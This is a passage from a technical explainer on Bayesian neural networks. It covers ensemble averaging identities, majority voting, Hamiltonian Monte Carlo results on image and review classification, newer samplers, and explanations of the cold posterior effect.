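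A linearised network can thus give different answers from the original when there are more than two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues say that extending their theory to this case is not straightforward. The changes may still be small in practice. In the image experiments in Immer and colleagues' main comparison, linearised averaging changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Different weights, same function

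Some uncertainty about the weights doesn't affect predictions, as with the swapped hidden units mentioned earlier, and more data doesn't remove it. For example, the hidden units in a network with five of them can be arranged in 120 ways, and the posterior stays spread over all of these arrangements.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses a second source of such uncertainty, which arises when a network has more units than it needs. For example, a unit that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones might have input weight 2 and output weight 3. For a positive input x, it contributes 3 × 2x = 6x. Two such units with input and output weights (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4) contribute 2.16x and 3.84x, which also add up to 6x. The squared weights add up to 13 in both cases, so the usual preference for small weights doesn't distinguish them.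 The unit can be split like this in infinitely many ways, which together form a continuous region of the posterior that never shrinks.

Rügamer proved that as the data accumulate, the variance of the predictions can go to zero while the variance of the weights does not. He checked this on artificial data from a network with five hidden units, using between 64 and 16,384 examples. With more data, the average prediction and the plug-in prediction both converged to the true function. The total variance of the weights across all arrangements stayed constant, but the variance within any single arrangement disappeared. Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers rarely moved from one arrangement to another, but this didn't harm the predictions because the other arrangements are copies that predict the same thing.

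So a wide posterior over weights is not evidence that averaging will matter. This is compatible with the theory of singular models, in which redundancy of this kind gives the average a lasting relative advantage. In that theory both risks shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the difference between them vanishes even though their ratio stays away from 1. Rügamer's result also concerns the limit of unlimited data and a network that can represent the truth, and his detailed analysis covers networks with one hidden layer. The medical networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained were far from that limit, since they gave different diagnoses for the same patients.

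### What averaging guarantees for squared error

When members of an ensemble do make different predictions, averaging them improves some measures with certainty. Let the members predict f₁, f₂ and so on, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and call their weighted average f̄. For a true value y, each error fᵢ − y equals (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y). Squaring this and taking the weighted average gives

Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

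because the deviations fᵢ − f̄ average to zero and the cross term vanishes. The left side is the average loss of the members, and the first term on the right is the loss of their average. The last term is the spread, which is what averaging gains.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, built their method on this identity and called the last term the ambiguity. It is never negative, and it is zero when the members agree. Krogh and Vedelsby write that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. The ambiguity doesn't contain y, so researchers can measure it without knowing the true answers.

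In the temperature example, predictions of 10, 20 and 22 degrees with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 averaged 16.5. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 21. The squared errors of the three explanations are 121, 1 and 1, with a weighted average of 49. The average prediction has a squared error of 20.25, and the difference, 28.75, is the spread. Unlike the earlier proof that the Bayesian average is the best guess, this result doesn't require a correct prior or likelihood, because it holds for whatever value y takes. But it compares the average prediction's error only with the weighted average of the explanations' errors. The predictions of 20 and 22 were each off by just one degree, much closer than the average prediction.

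The gain from averaging depends on which single network is used for comparison. Under a linearised Laplace approximation, a randomly drawn parameter setting has an expected squared error equal to that of the trained network plus the spread. Averaging many draws removes the spread, so the average has a lower error than a single draw does on average, but the same error as the trained network. In a deep ensemble, by contrast, every member is an ordinary trained network, so the spread measures what a practitioner would gain by training several.

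### The same identity for log loss

If the members give the true answer probabilities pᵢ, their average log loss is −Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ, and the loss of their average is −ln Σ wᵢpᵢ. The spread is

ln Σ wᵢpᵢ − Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

The log loss of the averaged probabilities is also never higher than the members' average log loss, because the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It may still be higher than the best member's log loss.

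How much averaging lowers the log loss depends on which answer is true. Suppose two equally weighted networks give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75. If A is true, averaging lowers the log loss by 0.02, from the networks' mean of 0.31 to 0.29, and if B is true, it lowers the loss by 0.22, from a mean of 1.61 to 1.39. This improvement is guaranteed whichever answer is true, but averaging cannot change the best guess because both networks give A the higher probability.

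Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1 makes the spread independent of the outcome. If the results add up to Z before rescaling, dividing by Z adds ln Z to the log loss of every possible answer, so the spread is always −ln Z. In the example it is 0.07 for both answers. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, prefer this version for measuring disagreement and call it the closer counterpart to averaging in regression. They find that disagreement shrinks slowly as language models grow. This version differs from the Bayesian average, which averages the probabilities themselves.

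Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derive identities of this kind for a family of losses, each with its own way of combining the members. They warn that people often wrongly cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result as the reason all ensembles work. Their result applies only to squared error and the ordinary average.

### Majority votes can make more mistakes

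Error rate has no such guarantee. Suppose three classifiers choose between two classes by majority vote, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.064 + 0.288, and the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting among such independent classifiers raises accuracy if each is right more than half the time and lowers it if each is right less than half the time. The 60% case is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

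Few practitioners would use a two-class network that is right 40% of the time, but networks with an acceptable average accuracy can still do that badly on many inputs. Suppose each of the three networks is right 90% of the time on half of the inputs and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average accuracy of 60%. The majority is right 97.2% of the time on the easy half and 21.6% on the hard half, or 59.4% overall, which is slightly worse than a single network. As more networks are added, accuracy falls toward 50%, because the majority becomes nearly always right on the easy half and nearly always wrong on the hard half.

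Majority voting can at most double the members' average error rate, because the majority is wrong on an input only if at least half of the members are. For example, if 51 of 101 networks are wrong on 40% of inputs and all 101 are right on the rest, the average error rate is about 20% and the majority's is 40%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) calls cases that reach this limit pathological.

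Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, prove that a majority vote errs no more often than the average member if the ensemble meets a condition they call competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on a given input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2, W falls between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. Roughly, correct majorities up to any given margin must be at least as common as wrong majorities up to the same margin. The example with many voters fails the condition, because W is about 0.7 on half of the inputs and never lies between 0.3 and 0.5. All the ensembles they tested, including ensembles of neural networks and of decision trees, satisfied it.

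Voting can reduce the error rate by at most the rate at which two randomly chosen networks disagree. A vote can correct a network's error only where it differs from that network, and a randomly chosen network differs from the vote no more often than from another randomly chosen network, because the vote is the most popular answer. If networks err on 10% of inputs and two of them disagree on 4%, voting cannot bring the error rate below 6%.

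Theisen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the share of errors that voting removes in competent ensembles. The limit is D − 1 with two classes and 1.8D − 2.6 with ten, where D is the disagreement rate divided by the average error rate. When D is near 1, the theory allows voting to remove anything from none of the errors to all of them. D should be near 1 for the well-calibrated ensembles that Lockfisch and colleagues describe, whose members disagree about as often as they err.

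The uncertainty remains because disagreement can help or hurt. When one of three networks gives a different answer from the other two, a majority vote corrects its mistake if the other two are right, but discards the only correct answer if they are wrong. The networks disagree equally in both cases. Wood and colleagues find that the effect of diversity on error rate depends on the true labels, so no label-free term like the spread can be subtracted from the average member's loss to give the ensemble's loss. They advise against simply maximising diversity, which can also make the individual members worse.

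Theisen and colleagues found that the share of errors removed by voting rose almost linearly with D in six of eight experimental settings. Networks large enough to classify every training example correctly tended to have a low D and gained less from voting. Networks sampled almost exactly from the posterior had a D above 1 and gained a lot. However, those gains are relative to the average sampled network, which may be less accurate than an ordinarily trained one.

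## How accurate is a network when the average is computed almost exactly?

The theory behind averaging concerns the exact posterior, but most experiments use rough approximations to it. A rough average may predict badly because of the approximation, and a deep ensemble may predict well for reasons that have little to do with the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) removes much of this ambiguity. Given enough time, it draws parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability, so a plain average of their predictions approaches the Bayesian average.

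### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, step by step

Picture a landscape above the space of parameter settings, with height

U(w) = −ln p(D|w) − ln p(w)

This is the loss that ordinary training minimises, so low ground means high posterior density. The method never needs p(D), because only differences in height matter. Ordinary training sends a ball downhill and stops it near the bottom. HMC lets the ball slide without friction and records its position at intervals. Each round has four steps:

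1. Give the ball a random push, by drawing a momentum m for every parameter from a standard bell curve.
2. Let it slide for a fixed time. The computer simulates this in many small steps. In each one it adjusts the momentum by half a step according to the slope, moves the parameters one step along the momentum, and adjusts the momentum by another half step.
3. Compare the total energy, U(w) + |m|²/2, before and after. Frictionless motion conserves energy, so any change is a simulation error. If the energy has not risen, accept the new setting. If it has risen by an amount h, accept with probability e^(−h), and otherwise return to the old setting and count it again.
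4. Record the setting, discard the momentum and start again.

Suppose there is one parameter, and its posterior is a standard bell curve, so U(w) = w²/2. The ball starts at w = 1 and receives a random push of 0.5, for a total energy of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. It rolls back and forth, and after a quarter of a cycle it is at w = 0.5 with momentum −1 and the same energy. The new setting equals the random push and doesn't depend on the old setting, so it is a fresh draw from the posterior. A crude simulation with three steps of 0.5 ends at w = 0.57 with an energy of 0.604. Because the energy fell, the sampler accepts the new setting. If the energy had risen by 0.1, the sampler would have accepted it with probability 0.90.

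A network's posterior is much less regular, and successive draws remain somewhat alike. But the slide carries the weights a long way in one round. A sampler that moved them in random directions would have to take tiny steps to avoid ruining the fit. The accept-or-reject step corrects the simulation's errors, so the draws occur in the right proportions in the long run. Researchers discard the draws from the first rounds, called the burn-in, because those draws still depend on the starting point.

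The drawback is that every small step requires computing the slope of the loss over the entire training set, which takes about as much computation as one epoch (a full pass through the data) of ordinary training.

### Early results on small problems

Radford Neal brought the method from physics to neural networks in the 1990s and described it in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996). His networks were small by later standards. In 2003, Neal and Jianguo Zhang won a feature selection challenge at the NIPS machine learning conference, in which some tasks had many more input features than training examples. Their entry combined Bayesian neural networks with feature selection and a second Bayesian method, Dirichlet diffusion trees, so it's unclear how much averaging over the networks' parameters contributed to the win.

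Srivastava and colleagues (2014) provide a more direct comparison in *Dropout*. On one task, predicting from genetic features how cells in different tissues splice the pieces of a gene together, a Bayesian neural network from earlier work scored best, followed by a network trained with dropout and then one trained without it. The score measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, so it is closer to log loss than to accuracy. The data set was also small, which leaves more uncertainty about the parameters, so averaging can help more.

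### A near-exact average on image classification

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied the method to a ResNet-20, a modern image classifier with 20 layers and roughly 270,000 parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the data would divide evenly among 512 TPU devices (Google's chips for neural networks).

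They made two changes to the network so that the posterior would be well defined and smooth. The usual ResNet normalises its internal signals across each batch of images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. They replaced this with a normalisation that treats each image separately. They also chose a smooth activation function, which raised the share of accepted moves.

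The prior for each weight was a bell curve with variance 1/5. The experiment used three chains, which are independent samplers with different random starts. Each chain ran for 290 rounds, of which 50 were discarded and 240 kept. Each round took 70,248 small steps, and each step required one pass through the training data. The total was about 61 million passes (3 × 290 × 70,248), compared with 500 for the single trained network. One sample took about an hour.

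They report an accuracy of 83.44% for one trained network, 88.49% for an ensemble of 50, and 89.64% for HMC. The HMC figure appears to be the mean accuracy of single chains, because it comes from a comparison of methods in which they treat each chain as a separate run. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, downloaded the published samples and pooled all three chains, and the resulting average is right on 90.68% of the test images.

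Averaging over the posterior produced 932 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, compared with 1,656 for the single network and 1,151 for the ensemble of 50 trained networks. It removed 44% of the single network's errors, and the ensemble achieved about 70% of that improvement. The ensemble's error rate was still 2.2 percentage points higher than the posterior average's, well above the chance error of about 0.3 points for a test set this size.

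The accuracy gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where Balabanov and colleagues calculate 67.39% for the pooled HMC chains and 62.84% for their own ensemble of 50 trained networks. That ensemble gave the same answer as the HMC average on only 71% of the images, compared with 92.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Film reviews and regression

Izmailov and colleagues also classified film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative, using a small text network with many more parameters than there were reviews. They ran three chains and kept 1,200 samples. The average was more accurate than one trained network, a deep ensemble and the approximations they tried that needed less computation. In a shorter run with 80 samples, the average classified 86.6% of the reviews correctly, compared with 86.3% and 86.9% when they used two priors with different shapes.

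With two classes, averaging cannot change any answer if the logit varies symmetrically around the trained network's logit. This is the case for a linearised network whose weights follow a bell curve centred on the trained weights. HMC uses the original nonlinear network, where the logit need not have this symmetry, so averaging can move the boundary between positive and negative reviews, and here that improved accuracy.

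The tests of numerical prediction used five standard data sets, ranging from 277 training examples (yachts) to 10,740 (naval propulsion). The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and each test was repeated on 20 random splits of the data. HMC usually had the lowest squared error, often by a wide margin. The exception was Boston house prices, where two ways of averaging that need less computation did slightly better. The comparison included one trained network but no deep ensemble, so it doesn't show how much of the gain an ensemble would have achieved.

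### Single samples are worse than trained networks

The difference in accuracy between the HMC average and a trained network combines the effect of drawing networks from the posterior instead of training one with the effect of averaging their predictions. Comparing the average with the individual draws isolates the effect of averaging.

Izmailov and colleagues describe the individual samples as inferior to ordinarily trained networks because their training loss is higher. The earlier example with 1,000 independent weights suggests why. Nearly all the probability lies far from the peak, so a typical sample fits the data less tightly than the setting that training searches for. If a single CIFAR-10 sample is less accurate than a trained network, then averaging improved on a single sample by more than the 7.2 points that separate the trained network from the full average.

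Their plots of individual test images show how this happens. On some images, almost every sample gives the correct class a probability near 1. On others, that probability jumps between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to the next. Many of these samples give a wrong class a high probability, but it isn't always the same wrong class, and they don't all fail on the same images, so the correct class can still have the highest average probability.

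This also makes a single posterior draw a poor substitute for the average. Someone who can use only one network is better off training it in the ordinary way.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

Training without data augmentation handicapped both sides of the CIFAR-10 comparison. Practitioners normally add shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, but Izmailov and colleagues did not, because random changes to the images would make the posterior density random, and altered copies of one image are not independent observations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who introduced the ResNet, reported 91.25% accuracy for one 20-layer network trained with augmentation, slightly more than the 90.68% that HMC reached after 61 million passes.

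The two figures are not directly comparable, since He and colleagues also used all the training images and a different normalisation, but they limit what the experiment can show. Given the same images and the same network, averaging over the posterior was much more accurate than choosing one setting, but it did not produce a more accurate classifier than ordinary practice does. Augmentation probably reduces the gain from averaging, because it rules out some of the parameter settings that the average would otherwise include. It also explains much of the conflict with the results of Wenzel and colleagues, who had found that the plain Bayesian average did worse than one trained network.

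The chains may also not have converged, in which case their samples would not represent the whole posterior. One check is the ratio of the variation across all three chains to the variation within each. A ratio near 1 means that a single chain covers the same range as all three. For the predicted probabilities, the ratio was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also low for most individual weights, but very large for some, so the chains were exploring different regions of parameter space.

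Poor coverage of the weights need not matter, because many regions are copies that make the same predictions. But the predictions had not fully converged. On CIFAR-10, one chain and the other two combined chose the same class for only 94% of the images, and pooling the chains raised accuracy by one percentage point over a single chain. Longer runs might change the result somewhat, and the trend so far suggests they would improve it. No check can rule out that every chain missed a region holding most of the posterior probability.

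The choice of prior seems less of a concern. In shorter runs on CIFAR-10 and IMDB, the average was more accurate than the single trained network at every prior variance Izmailov and colleagues tried, although very narrow priors reduced the gain. The type of test data matters more. On artificially corrupted images, the HMC average could be less accurate than one trained network.

Networks can also reach high accuracy without a near-exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues tested several samplers that estimate the slope from small batches of images and skip the accept-or-reject step. Three reached between 89.3% and 89.6%, about the same as a single HMC chain. Balabanov and colleagues trained 50 networks with dropout and left it on when predicting. This gave 90.82% on CIFAR-10 and 68.49% on CIFAR-100, both slightly above the pooled HMC average. The result shows that 50 networks can be enough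 to reach this accuracy, but it isn't independent confirmation, because they had adjusted the dropout rates to match the HMC results.

### Faster samplers since 2021

Training for 61 million epochs takes too much computation for a practical classifier, so later work has tried to keep the benefit with less. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary deep ensemble, then start one sampler from each network. The sampler moves through parameter space at a constant speed, while random noise and the slope of the loss change its direction. Each sampler takes 50,000 steps to settle and tune itself, then 10,000 more, from which the researchers keep 100 or 1,000 parameter settings.

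They leave out the accept-or-reject step because in large networks it forces the sampler to take very small steps. Instead, they keep the simulation's energy error low by adjusting the step size. The samples therefore come from a slightly distorted posterior, but sampling takes much less time. On their largest regression set, sampling took 19.5 minutes on top of 12.4 minutes for training the ensemble. An earlier sampler based on HMC took 153 minutes.

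Their classification results separate the contributions of averaging around one solution and averaging across several:

| Task (number of parameters) | One trained network | One chain | Deep ensemble | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals (850) | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Income (2,386) | 84.3% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| IMDB reviews (68,448) | 71.5% | 71.4% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
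| IMDB reviews (55,778) | 77.9% | 75.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| IMDB reviews (106,190) | 78.6% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Handwritten digits (7,452) | 91.6% | 93.9% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Clothing images (7,452) | 74.2% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Clothing images (61,706) | 89.0% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |

The full average beat the typical single network on every task, by 0.2 to 14.3 points. It beat the deep ensemble on six tasks, tied it on one and trailed it by 0.1 points on another. The text networks gained almost nothing in accuracy. The radar test set has only about 70 cases, so the gain there is two more correct answers.

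For clothing images, averaging added 14.3 points for the small network and 3.5 for the larger one, perhaps because the larger network made fewer mistakes without averaging. Most of the small network's gain came from combining separately trained solutions, and sampling around one solution added only 2.5 points. With the larger network, one chain did as well as the whole ensemble.

The sampler had lower squared error than the ensemble on all six regression sets. On a set about the noise of aircraft wings, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.309 for the ensemble and 0.206 for the sampler, a 56% reduction in squared error. On protein data, the typical error fell from 0.742 to 0.702, which reduced squared error by about 10%. The largest proportional reduction was on the energy needs of buildings, where the typical error fell from 0.120 to 0.034 and squared error fell by about 92%.

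Averaging probably explains only part of this large drop. The ensemble's training stops once the error on held-out data no longer improves, while the sampler continues from the same networks for another 60,000 steps and may find settings that fit better. These regression networks also had just two hidden layers of 16 units, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

### Larger networks

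Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted the sampler to small batches of data, which larger training sets require. A slope estimated from a small batch is noisy, and they used this noise in place of the random changes of direction. The noise is stronger for some parameters than for others, which would distort the samples, so they rescaled the parameters to even it out. They also rejected any step with an unusually large energy error. Without this check, the sampler failed completely on large networks.

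On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million parameters, a deep ensemble classified 89.95% of the images correctly and the new sampler 91.35%. An older sampler that repeatedly speeds up and slows down reached 91.40%. Sampling therefore still beat an ensemble on a network with forty times as many parameters as the ResNet-20, although with a different sampler.

The evidence is weaker for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with 22 million parameters. On a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, the new sampler reached 77.3% accuracy, the ensemble 76.9%, and two older samplers 76.4% and 75.8%. All three samplers still improved the average log probability of the correct class, from −0.99 to about −0.77 or −0.78. A better posterior approximation can therefore improve the probabilities considerably while hardly changing accuracy.

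Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, draw on these results to argue that sampling should replace simpler approximations as the main method of Bayesian deep learning. They write that sampling once took 10 or 100 times as long as the training that precedes it, but now takes about the same time. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that sampling added only 25% to the computation needed to train an ensemble of ten small ResNets on CIFAR-10.

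They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network on a realistic budget, and they call sampling an approximate method too. The 2025 experiments support this, since the chains' convergence ratios stayed clearly above the usual limit of 1.1. The newer results are therefore good evidence that averaging over sampled networks raises accuracy, often above an ensemble's, but they are weaker evidence about the exact Bayesian average than the HMC experiment is.

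Even when sampling is fast, predicting with the samples can be slow, because every new input has to pass through every stored network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one network, even when ten processor cores share the work. They recommend storing most of the samples and then compressing them into a smaller set that predicts nearly as well. For someone who mainly wants more correct answers, the choice is often between hundreds of samples and an ensemble of ten networks that is one or two points less accurate.

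## Why did some Bayesian averages do worse than one trained network?

In 2020, a year before the near-exact experiment on CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues reported the opposite result for the same kind of network. They sampled parameter settings from the posterior of a ResNet-20, using small batches of images, and averaged the predictions of 27 of them. The average classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.22% for one ordinarily trained network. The average also did worse than the trained network on IMDB film reviews, where it was right 81.95% of the time.

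Both averages improved when Wenzel and colleagues sharpened the posterior. They called this the cold posterior effect. The effect is puzzling because if the prior and likelihood are correct, any change to the posterior should make predictions worse on average.

The trained networks had two advantages in these comparisons, but neither explains why sharpening helped. On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues tuned the single network's training separately, so it used a slightly different prior from the average. On IMDB, they reported the single network's best test accuracy from any point in training, which overstates its accuracy.

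### What the temperature does

The sharpened posterior is

p_T(w|D) ∝ (p(D|w) p(w))^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower T gives more of the weight to the settings that were already most probable. If one setting has three times the density of another at T = 1, it has nine times the density at T = 1/2 and 59,049 times at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest peak, which gives the plug-in prediction.

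Setting T = 0.1 is like counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. For the coin that landed heads three times, the average probability of heads rises from 0.80 to 0.97. For 1,000 independent weights with standard bell curves, the typical distance from the peak falls from 32 to 10. Individual samples therefore fit the training data more closely, as ordinarily trained networks do, but the prediction is still an average over many parameter settings.

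On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose clearly once the temperature T was below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the trained network's accuracy of 92.22%. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Izmailov and colleagues later reran the CIFAR-10 code and got 87.46% at T = 1 and 91.12% at T = 0.1.

Some studies raise only the likelihood to the power 1/T and leave the prior unchanged. With a bell-curve prior, this differs from the formula above only in the width of the prior.

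### Altered copies of the training images

Wenzel and colleagues used data augmentation during sampling. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the code, they switched this off and also tried two ways of normalising the network's internal signals. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across each batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Each image separately | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
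| Across each batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Each image separately | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Sharpening the posterior raised accuracy by about four points when training used augmentation (altered copies of the data), but lowered it when training did not. With batch normalisation, augmentation added only half a point under the ordinary posterior (T = 1) but almost six points under the sharpened one (T = 0.1).

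Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. Suppose the sampler picks one of K altered copies of an image at random whenever it needs that image. In the long run, each copy's log-likelihood has a weight of 1/K, so the K copies together count as one observation. This would be right if the copies were identical, but if they were as informative as K separate images, it would understate the evidence by a factor of K, and raising the likelihood to the power K would correct it.

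Shifted and mirrored photographs lie in between, so some sharpening is reasonable, but the right amount isn't obvious. Kapoor and colleagues derived a likelihood that accounts for the dependence between copies, but it was much harder to sample from and brought no significant benefit over sharpening.

Augmentation probably explains most of the CIFAR-10 result. But when Wenzel and colleagues tested without augmentation or batch normalisation, accuracy was still slightly higher at T = 0.0193 (87.8%) than at T = 1 (87.1%), although log loss was almost the same. The IMDB experiment didn't use augmentation, so its result needs another explanation.

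### Labels cleaner than the model expects

A model that assumes noisy labels tends to fit them less closely, which can change its predictions as well as its confidence. For example, suppose an unknown number has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of it gives 2. The best estimate of the number is 1 if the measurement noise has variance 1, but 1.98 if the noise has variance 0.01.

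In regression, the modeller can set the noise level directly, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that the usual likelihood for classification has no such setting. If every set of class probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the expected probability of a label's class after seeing that one label is only 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes, this is about 2%. Raising the likelihood to the power 100, which corresponds to T = 0.01, increases the expected probability to 50.5%. These figures only illustrate the problem, because a real network's prior does not treat all class probabilities as equally likely.

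Labels in standard image sets are unusually reliable because the people who built them left out ambiguous pictures. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) models this by assuming that S people label each image independently and that the image is kept only if they all agree. The probability of a unanimous label is then the probability of a single label raised to the power S. Suppose one parameter setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A single label of "cat" favours the first setting by a factor of 1.5, but seven unanimous labels favour it by a factor of 17. Counting the seven labels as one therefore understates the evidence, and using T = 1/S for the likelihood roughly corrects this.

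Aitchison tested the idea in three ways:

- About 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Sharpening helped a lot when a network learned from one label per image, but much less when it learned from all 50.
- When Aitchison added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels, the effect disappeared and eventually reversed.
- In a collection of galaxy images, Aitchison compared the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most with 12,500 chosen at random. Lowering the temperature cut the test error by a factor of about three on the first set, but changed it by only about 20% on the second.

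The first test is weaker than it looks because using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as sharpening does. Aitchison acknowledges this but argues that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. The galaxy comparison is more informative because both sets went through the same procedure.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found evidence that careful labelling is not enough to cause the effect. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, are both curated, yet without augmentation T = 1 was close to optimal on both. Noci and colleagues could produce the effect by labelling images with trained networks and discarding those on which the networks disagreed, but only if they filtered the test images too.

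Kapoor and colleagues tried to correct the model instead of the temperature by changing the prior to favour confident predictions on the training images, whatever the predicted class. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did best at T = 0.001 with the usual model, but with the changed prior it performed roughly the same at all temperatures and was near its best at T = 1. This suggests that much of the benefit of sharpening came from reducing how much label error the model assumed.

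### Unsuitable priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the poor results. When they drew untrained ResNet-20 networks at random from it, each one tended to assign nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. Such a prior doesn't seem to match what anyone believes about image classifiers. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect, which grew stronger in larger networks.

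Varying the size of the training set also tests the prior. The log-likelihood has one term per example, while the log-prior counts only once, so a bad prior should do more harm when there are fewer examples. Noci and colleagues trained networks without augmentation on random subsets of SVHN, ranging from 4,096 to 32,768 images. Sharpening reduced log loss on the smaller sets, and the reduction was larger for smaller sets. Curation cannot easily explain this, because a random subset is as carefully labelled as the full dataset.

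Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. Noci and colleagues report that Fortuin and colleagues tried priors with heavier tails than a bell curve, which allow more large weights. These priors improved fully connected networks and weakened the effect. In convolutional networks, the usual type for images, they could remove the effect but improved performance less. Kapoor and colleagues add that the new priors did not remove the effect in convolutional networks trained with augmentation, and that in one case without augmentation, on clothing images, the effect was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy.

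The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures, with 50 runs each, in Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games. The networks played clearly better at lower temperatures. The learner starts with little data, so its prior has a lot of influence. The paper also cites a proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, lowering the temperature does not affect predictive performance.

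### Sampling error

The 27 sampled networks might also have represented the posterior badly. Samplers that use small batches can spread their draws too widely. If that happened here, lowering the temperature would partly correct the error.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for this problem in several ways. In small networks, with data generated from the assumed model, their sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and T = 1 was best for both. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect on either real task. They also estimated that with unlimited samples, log loss on CIFAR-10 at T = 1 would fall from 0.358 to 0.341, which is still worse than at low temperatures.

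Sampling error therefore seems unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 result, especially since the effect did not appear in the reruns without augmentation, which used the same sampler. Noci and colleagues also cite Adlam and colleagues (2020) on Gaussian process regression, a curve-fitting method whose posterior has an exact formula and so involves no sampling error. The effect still appeared there when the model assumed too much noise.

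On IMDB, by contrast, the sampler was very sensitive to its settings. Removing a step that rescales each layer's parameters lowered accuracy from 81.95% to 51.3%, barely better than guessing, while similar changes on CIFAR-10 moved accuracy by less than two points. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same IMDB code with its default settings and got 85.5% at T = 1, 3.5 points more than Wenzel and colleagues had reported. They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and both accuracy and log loss were best at T = 1. The original IMDB result was therefore probably due largely to poor sampling.

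### Underfitting

Several of these causes make the posterior give too much weight to parameter settings that fit the data poorly. This happens if augmented copies count for too little, if the model assumes noisy labels, or if the prior strongly favours the wrong functions. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that includes a paper by Zhang and colleagues, argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits in this way.

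Lowering the temperature always reduces the average training loss U(w) of the sampled settings. For the 1,000 independent weights, U averages 500 above its minimum at T = 1 and 50 above it at T = 0.1. The closer fit improves predictions if the posterior was underfitting and worsens them if it was already overfitting. Aitchison's experiment with wrong labels fits this account, because a network that fits wrong labels closely learns their errors. Noci and colleagues also describe earlier statistical work in which a wrong model overfitted and a temperature above 1 improved its predictions.

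Underfitting explains why such different changes can produce the same effect, but not which assumption is wrong in a given case. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2023 review, concluded that researchers had not yet fully explained the effect. Noci and colleagues produced it with artificial curation, augmentation and small training sets, each on its own, and they doubt a single simple fix exists.

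### Priors and approximations compared

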